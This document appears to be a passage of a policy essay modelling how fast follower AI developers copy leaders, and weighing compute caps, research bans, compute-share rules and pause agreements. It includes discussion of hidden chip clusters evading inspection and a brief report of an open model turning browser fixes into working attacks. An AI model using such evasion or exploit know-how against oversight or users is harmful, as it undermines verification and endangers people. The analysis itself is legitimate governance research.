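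AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so followers seem to have caught up somewhat on cyber tasks. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the jump in ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. By October, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed results for the newer GLM-5.3, the lag on Epoch AI's cyber index was six to seven months. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so Epoch AI's longer lag does not prove that the gap has grown again.

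Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because followers may tune their models to those benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some of the outside companies that run open models for private tests run them badly.

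### The falling cost of catching up

Another way to measure how fast followers can catch up is by how quickly the compute they need to do so falls. MIRI estimated in late 2025 that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI identified the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models gives the yearly reduction in compute at that score. The median reduction across scores is 16-fold, and an average that gives more weight to scores with better data is 57-fold.

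For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the index than the company's Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier and used about ten times as much training compute.

Critics objected that a few wasteful models drive the result. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B used enormous amounts of compute for their ability, so later models easily beat them on efficiency. When the analyst removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The spread between scores is a more serious problem, because the compute needed fell twofold a year at one score and 30,000-fold at another, which cannot be a real trend. The method also selects the models with the lowest compute estimates, so an estimate that is much too low can determine the trend.

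Other objections are that newer models may have trained for these benchmarks or seen their questions, and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which the method doesn't count. The analyst's overall guess is that the training compute needed to match a given model falls about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. That guess implied that somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP a year later. A critic who considered the method unreliable still predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, and agreed that threefold was too low.

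Under either forecast, training a model of that quality would take far less compute than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows. If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, a developer under such a cap could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP after about 20 months. At 60-fold a year it would take about 13 months, compared with over four years at the older threefold rate.

These rates do not measure δ, though, because they follow whichever developer is cheapest at an old capability. That may be the leader, which distils its own models into smaller ones. The rates also include savings that depend on someone having already trained a stronger model. If a cap stopped anyone from training stronger models to distil from, those savings would shrink once permitted models had caught up with the strongest existing one.

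### From a lag to a copying rate

When the gap has settled, the calendar lag equals (1 − a/v)/δ, where v is the leader's speed and a the speed of the follower's own research. Solving for the copying rate gives

$$\delta = \frac{1 - a/v}{\text{lag}}$$

A lag of four months, or a third of a year, therefore implies δ = 3 per year if the follower does no research of its own. If its own research runs at half the leader's speed, δ is 1.5 per year, because copying has to supply only the other half.

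The unknown ratio a/v matters as much as the lag. It can be estimated from the 12 months that Gan's follower would need to catch a leader that stopped. With that figure, the constant-speed version of the model gives both a/v and δ, and the last column of the table shows the result.

| Lag | δ if the follower does no research | δ if it works at half the leader's speed | δ if it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped |
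|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

Gan's own figure for a six-month lag is about 1.3, lower than the 1.6 in the table, because research in his full model accelerates while the follower catches up.

These values could be too high for two reasons. Leaders use models internally before releasing them, so the true lag is longer than the one between public models. If AI has recently sped up the leader, the gap is still growing towards its new level, and today's lag is shorter than the formula assumes.

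On the other hand, open models lag partly because their developers train them with less compute, and a cap would remove that handicap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 on the ECI and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to data that Edwards and Emberson published. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 and took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by a speculative estimate. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute. Distillation and training for benchmarks may explain part of this, but followers with the same training compute as leaders may be less than four months behind, or not behind at all.

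The values also describe only followers like Moonshot and Zhipu. Within a single month in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on the ECI. These companies copy each other so quickly, or do such similar research, that it is hard to say who leads. A country without a strong AI company would copy far more slowly than Moonshot or Zhipu.

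For capable followers, δ is probably between 0.75 and 3, and 1.5 is a reasonable middle value. The feedback strength k is at most roughly 0.6, just below that range, so a gap between today's leading developers and such followers should not yet compound. Slower copying or stronger feedback could change that.

### How quickly other industries learn from rivals

A copying rate of 1 or more is fast but not unusual. In the model, a follower that only copies trails the leader by 1/δ years, so δ = 1 means a delay of one year. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its appearance.

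*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study using a different method, found much longer delays. It measured how old scientific papers and patented technology usually are when other organisations cite them. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, and the technology delay is equivalent to a δ of about 0.2. Citations probably exaggerate the delay, because a firm has to use an idea, get results and publish them before a citation appears. Mansfield's figures probably understate it, because a firm can know how a rival's process works before it can run it. AI developers appear to be at the fast end, perhaps because they need little new equipment to try a new training method.

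Copying can also slow down across a whole economy. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates attribute much of the recent decline in new and fast-growing American companies to a weaker spread of knowledge from leading firms to laggards. They find that patenting has become more concentrated in the firms that already hold the most patents, especially since 2000, and suspect that leaders use patents to keep rivals from learning. In *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (Economic Innovation Group, 2023), they add that as the gap widens, followers see less chance of catching up and invest less in trying.

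The model can include this discouragement by letting the follower's own speed a fall by m powers of ten a year for every power of ten of gap. The gap then settles at (v − a)/(δ − m) powers of ten. With v = 1, a = 0.5, δ = 1 and m = 0.3, the leader ends up about 5 times ahead instead of 3. If m exceeded δ, the gap would grow without limit, even if AI contributed nothing to research. A government that sees AI as a matter of national security would probably spend more as it fell behind, but a private company with investors to satisfy might give up.

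### When agents do the copying

AI agents should help followers most with rebuilding a rival's method. A follower that knows what the method achieves has a clear target, and agents do best when they can check their own progress towards one. There is a similar case in computer security. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked out an unpublished attack from a public hint, much as a follower might work out a training method from a paper's vague description. But training methods are harder to check, because they need experiments, while an agent can quickly find out whether an attack works.

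Agents may also make the leader's discoveries harder to copy. If agents find most of a company's improvements, fewer of its researchers know the details, so those who leave take less with them. Agents also don't share findings informally at conferences, and they write papers only if the company wants them. Many of the improvements agents have found so far are small adjustments to one particular training program, which would be of little use to a follower with different code. Hundreds of these adjustments together could give the leader an advantage that is hard to explain briefly. On the other hand, if agents record every experiment, a thief could steal a complete account of the company's research.

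A fall in δ would change the efficiency gap more than a proportionally equal rise. With v = 1 and a = 0.5, a δ of 1.5 gives a gap of about 2.2. If agents doubled δ to 3, the gap would settle at about 1.5. If secrecy halved δ to 0.75, the gap would settle at about 4.6, and at a δ of 0.5 it would settle at 10. Of these values of δ, only 0.5 is below the rough limit on k.

### What a cap would leave open

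A cap on each training run would not stop anyone from publishing, hiring or stealing, and it would make it quicker to rebuild leaders' discoveries. The MIRI draft is stricter. It bans research into better algorithms, which would stop leaders from openly making new discoveries and followers from legally rebuilding them.

Distillation would also remain possible under the cap. Generating the teacher's answers is inference, which the cap does not limit. Training the student counts as a training run, but a small one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. One pass over DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens would therefore take less than 10²¹ FLOP for a model of 32 billion parameters, and the MIRI draft does not restrict training below 10²² FLOP. A pass over the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would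 need the inspectors' approval but is only a fiftieth of the cap.

The best teachers would be models trained before the cap, which the draft lets their owners keep running. If a leader sold access to such a model, every customer could use it to train better models within the limit, but if the leader kept it private, only the leader would benefit. The leader could also distil the model more thoroughly than any customer, because it can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token as well as on the teacher's final text.

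An old teacher model would become less useful as permitted models approached its level. After that, followers could distil only from the leader's newest permitted models, and only if the leader gave them access.

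## Which rules would narrow the gap, and what would they cost?

In the model, the efficiency gap between two similar developers settles at (v − a)/(δ − k) powers of ten, as long as k is below δ. A rule can narrow the gap by slowing the leader's own research more than the follower's, by weakening the feedback k, or by speeding up copying. Most proposed rules come from people who want to slow AI development as a whole, so any effect on the gap is a by-product.

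### Banning research into better algorithms

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. Its training limits alone would leave a leader free to look for better methods, so Article VIII also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that work across scattered sites or stay under the FLOP limits, new techniques for making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international office would class each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. Governments would have to stop prohibited research, along with its funding, teaching and publication, and let the office review controlled research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

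If everyone obeyed, the ban would keep the gap at its current size, because the leader would stop discovering new methods and followers could no longer legally rebuild the ones it already had. Partial obedience would have a similar effect. If the ban cut research and copying to a tenth of their speeds in the main example (v = 0.1, a = 0.05 and δ = 0.1), the efficiency gap would stay at about 3 and the calendar lag would grow from six months to five years. The leader would make only as much progress in those five years as it makes in six months without the ban.

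The article restricts improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the compute needed, but Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Most improvements that AI agents have found so far are worth a per cent or two each. The article's wording could let a developer collect hundreds of them because no single one is dramatic.

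To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would mainly interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors who review training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also treat unfamiliar methods as evidence of banned research. Scher and colleagues think this could work because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical.

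That argument weakens as AI systems take over the research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. Anthropic alone was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time in August 2026. Inspectors would have to monitor chip use, either to detect forbidden work or to check that only approved models were running. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, so they would have to inspect very small clusters.

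Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The closest precedent they cite is an American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. A 1979 court case might have settled whether that law violates the right to free speech, but the government dropped the case. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

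### Only older models for AI research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published several options for slowing AI development in the United States, and it would use broadly similar rules in an international agreement. One option would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. It would not restrict human researchers.

If the rule applied to leader and follower alike, each one's research speed would depend on how efficient it was nine months ago. With τ for that delay, the equation for the gap becomes

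$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (v - a) + k\,G(t-\tau) - \delta\,G(t)$$

If k exceeds δ, the gap still compounds however long the delay is, but the rule slows it. With k = 1.5, δ = 1 and a nine-month delay, the gap, measured in powers of ten, grows by about 28 per cent a year in the long run, compared with 65 per cent without the rule. If k is smaller than δ, the gap settles at the same level as it would without the rule, but takes longer to get there.

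A rule that applied only to the leader would have a much stronger effect. A follower six months behind could use its newest models, which would be about three months ahead of the ones the leader was allowed to use. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would sell new models to the public before using them for their own research. A foreign follower could then rent the leader's best model and use it for AI research months before the leader could.

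The AI Futures Project also mentions a fixed ceiling on the capability of models used for AI research. This would narrow the gap more reliably. Once the follower had a model at the ceiling, both developers would have equally good AI researchers, and further efficiency gains would not produce better ones. The leader could still run more copies, and better methods would still reduce the compute each copy needs. The AI Futures Project thinks a permanent ceiling would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

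Auditors would enforce either version by checking whether a model's work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. It expects the age rule to appeal to people who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so companies lose little by following the rule.

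### Reserving compute for customers and safety

Another option from the AI Futures Project would control how companies divide their compute. At least 70 per cent would go to running models for outside customers, and at least 25 per cent to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Tom's Hardware estimates that only about a third of Anthropic's compute spending went to outside users in the first half of 2026, so the company would have to roughly double that share to comply.

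In Gan's model, a developer at full speed spends half its compute on capability research, and its pace grows with the square root of that compute. On those assumptions, cutting the share to 5 per cent would reduce the pace to about a third. If the rule applied to both developers in the main example, the efficiency gap would settle at about 1.4 instead of 3, and the lag would stay at six months. If it applied only to the leader, the follower's own research would be faster, and the follower would overtake the leader after about 16 months.

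That last result depends on how good the follower is without copying. Gan assumes a much weaker follower, in which case the leader could stay ahead by using as little as 0.86 per cent of its compute for research.

A percentage rule allows every developer to use the same share of its compute for research, so a leader with ten times the follower's chips would still have ten times its research compute. An absolute limit would allow every developer the same fixed amount, so any follower that could obtain that much compute would match the leader's number of experiments and AI researchers. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits as a possible design but does not develop them.

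Auditors with the same access as a company's own staff would check the shares, and whistleblowers could help. A company might cheat by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. It doesn't expect auditors to reliably tell safety research from capability research, so it would require companies to publish the work. A company that did capability research on this compute would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals.

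Publication would also speed up copying a little, and it could make the safety research worse, because companies would keep their production code out of experiments they had to publish. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some secrets, start the safety minimum at 5 per cent and raise it once the rule was working. It admits another drawback, which is that fixed shares gain most of the extra time at low levels of capability, when the danger is smaller.

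### A cap that falls as algorithms improve

Barnett argues that governments would have to lower a fixed cap once developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. He counts models that could automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous.

The effect on the gap depends on whose progress regulators match when they cut the cap. Suppose the leader's efficiency triples each year, the follower's doubles, including gains from methods it copies, and regulators cut the cap to a third of its level each year. The table gives effective compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, measured relative to the follower's starting methods. The leader starts three times as efficient as the follower.

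| Year | Cap (FLOP) | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 3 | 1 | 3× |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 | 0.67 | 4.5× |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3 | 0.44 | 6.8× |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 3 | 0.30 | 10× |

The leader's effective compute stays constant, while the follower's falls by a third each year. The efficiency gap would grow by half each year under a fixed cap too, so the cuts do not cause the widening. But they make each of the follower's new models worse than the last, whereas under a fixed cap its models would keep improving. If the rules allowed it, the follower would sensibly keep using its first model, and the gap between the best models in use would stay at its starting size. A newcomer with the follower's methods but no older model would be worse off. If the efficiency gap had already stopped growing, both developers would improve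 their efficiency threefold a year, and both would keep the same effective compute.

Regulators would need to know how fast the leader was improving, and the leader would benefit from hiding it. If regulators saw only the follower's progress and halved the cap each year to offset it, the follower's effective compute would stay constant while the leader's grew by half each year, reaching 3.4 times its starting level after three years. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would get some of the information they need by reviewing and testing models trained with more than 10²² FLOP.

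The right pace for lowering the cap is also very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to 60-fold a year, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might have to fall to 10²² in about four years at the low estimate, or in little more than one at the high estimate.

Scher and colleagues reject lowering the compute cap over time as a substitute for a research ban because the threshold for monitoring would have to fall with it. To give the same protection, the draft's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would have to fall threefold a year, to about five chips after one year and about one after two and a half. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and possibly infeasible.

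### Open research under Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, companies publish all their AI research, the opposite of a ban on publication. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Each country declares its chips, and inspectors audit the data centres. The two countries pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement.

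Open research would narrow the gap mainly by letting rivals copy the leader's discoveries. If publication tripled δ from 1 to 3 in the main example, the efficiency gap would settle at about 1.5 instead of 3, and the lag would shrink from six months to two. Developers in other countries could also get as close to the frontier as their chips allowed. The leader would probably slow down, because a company gains little from an expensive discovery that its rivals can use at once. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, along with easier verification and a wider public discussion of safety.

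In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant noted that most progress in the scenario comes from added compute, while the agreement deliberately holds algorithms back. This helps against covert projects, because a spy can steal an algorithm on a memory stick, but a secret project would still have to buy, house and power its chips. The drawback is a large stock of chips that either side could turn to training if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project worries that this could lead to very rapid progress, and includes a deterrent it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

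Another participant prefers the reverse, tightly limiting the chip supply without trying to stop algorithmic progress, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Nearly all progress would then come from algorithms, so the gap would depend even more on who kept their methods secret.

### Sharing or secrecy

Sharing algorithms narrows the gap, but it also lowers the compute that anyone needs to train a dangerous model. Secrecy keeps the compute requirement higher for outsiders but widens the gap. No rule on publication avoids this conflict, because a lagging developer that obeys the cap and a covert project that breaks it can learn from the same paper.

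By the MIRI draft's figures, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If published methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, the same cluster could train one in about ten weeks. If developers instead kept their methods secret and δ fell from 1 to 0.5, the hidden cluster would gain nothing, but the efficiency gap in the main example would grow from 3 to 10 and the lag from six months to a year.

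The effect of publishing better methods depends largely on whether they work at small scale. One defender of Plan A in the discussion estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and so doubts that a small laboratory could reach superintelligence through better methods. The MIT team's estimate for large training runs was similar. If that holds for future methods, publishing them would help a well-equipped follower much more than a hidden cluster. But a cap would push research towards methods that work in small runs, which a hidden cluster could use.

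A critic of Plan A in the same discussion called for the opposite policy. Governments would limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, make it a serious crime to pass it on, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The critic mainly wanted to slow the research. One respondent pointed out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Another objected that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The critic agreed that American secrecy aimed at foreign powers might lead those countries to invest more in their own research.

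Some kinds of sharing would barely change the gap. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want companies to publish more about the general science of AI, such as how extra compute improves models. They argue that this would not change the balance between leading companies in the United States and China, which probably know most of it already. They would keep some details of new breakthroughs out of public reports, and publishing those details would narrow a gap.

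Gan's simulations, which use the same illustrative inputs as the law of copying, support secrecy, at least for a cautious leader. If the leader pauses, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it copies lengthens it to 14.9 months. The leader uses the extra time for safety research, and the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Secrecy would not bring that benefit if the leader used it to race ahead.

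### When only the leader slows down

A government might adopt some of these rules before it had an international agreement. Gan simulated what happens if the leader follows a rule and a follower six months behind keeps racing. The simulations cover the whole of Gan's capability index, which takes about 18 months to cross at full speed. Gan assumes that without any rule, the leader's own development carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

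Requiring the leader to do its research with older models lowers that risk from 75 to 68 per cent if the follower is ignored. When a racing follower is included, the rule raises the global risk from 80 to 87 per cent. It slows the leader most when models are most capable and dangerous, so the follower pulls close to it then. A monthly ceiling on risk does worse for the same reason, lowering the leader's own risk to 65 per cent but raising the global risk to 97 per cent.

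| Rule for the leader | Global risk | Part that comes from the follower | Global risk if the follower also finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Research with older models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |

The middle two columns assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes, for example because the winner can stop the other's programme. If the follower carries on to the end, as in the last column, the older-model rule slightly lowers the global risk, from 99 to 97 per cent, instead of raising it. The warning about this rule therefore depends on the assumption that the danger ends when one country finishes.

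Rules on how compute is divided do much better under the first assumption, partly because they spread the delay over the whole period. Gan attributes their advantage over a simpler limit on research to the larger share of compute they give to safety. In these simulations, the follower never reacts to what the leader does, and nobody faces a cap on training runs. The results are a reason for caution about rules that bind one country, but they are little evidence about a cap that both countries obey.

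Narrowing the gap could also make an international agreement harder to keep. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, chip stocks keep growing, so a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years in. The leader has to notice and respond within that time. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months even at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two countries had equally capable AI, one that cheated would take the lead immediately, so monitoring could deter cheating only if a small lead were not decisive.

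Cheaper monitoring would help the agreement last longer. In Gan's example, both countries gain from keeping it for about 19 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32. If both countries instead promise to do the same amount of safety research, the 19 months become more than 25, because the pause is safer and cheating is less tempting.

### What slowing down would cost

Rules that slow the leader's research also delay any benefits from its models. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn that slower AI development could delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. They consider the risks of automated AI research serious but poorly measured, and propose that governments prepare now but restrict particular activities only once those cross a danger threshold. Companies would then move staff and compute from those activities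 to safety research or to wider use of existing models. Fist and colleagues expect that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

They also fear that governments might make the opposite mistake and do nothing until a disaster. Public anger could then produce a crude response, such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow the useful applications of AI along with the dangerous research.

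Fist and colleagues want near-term rules to do little harm if the danger never arrives, to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, and to create no new authority that is likely to be misused. A lasting ban on algorithm research fails the first test, because it would stop useful discoveries even if automated researchers turned out to add little. An age limit on research models would do less harm in that case, but a country that adopted it alone would put itself at a disadvantage. A minimum share of compute for customers would spread existing AI more widely, but at 70 per cent it would sharply reduce research whether or not the danger was real.

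Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They think the danger of extinction justifies this.

Some rules are easier to misuse than others. The AI Futures Project prefers, in principle, a cap on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, because it would slow development only where slowing makes it safer. But the group warns that a hostile government could use the assessors' judgment to punish a company it disliked. A limit on how companies divide their compute gives officials less discretion, because an auditor can count chip-hours.
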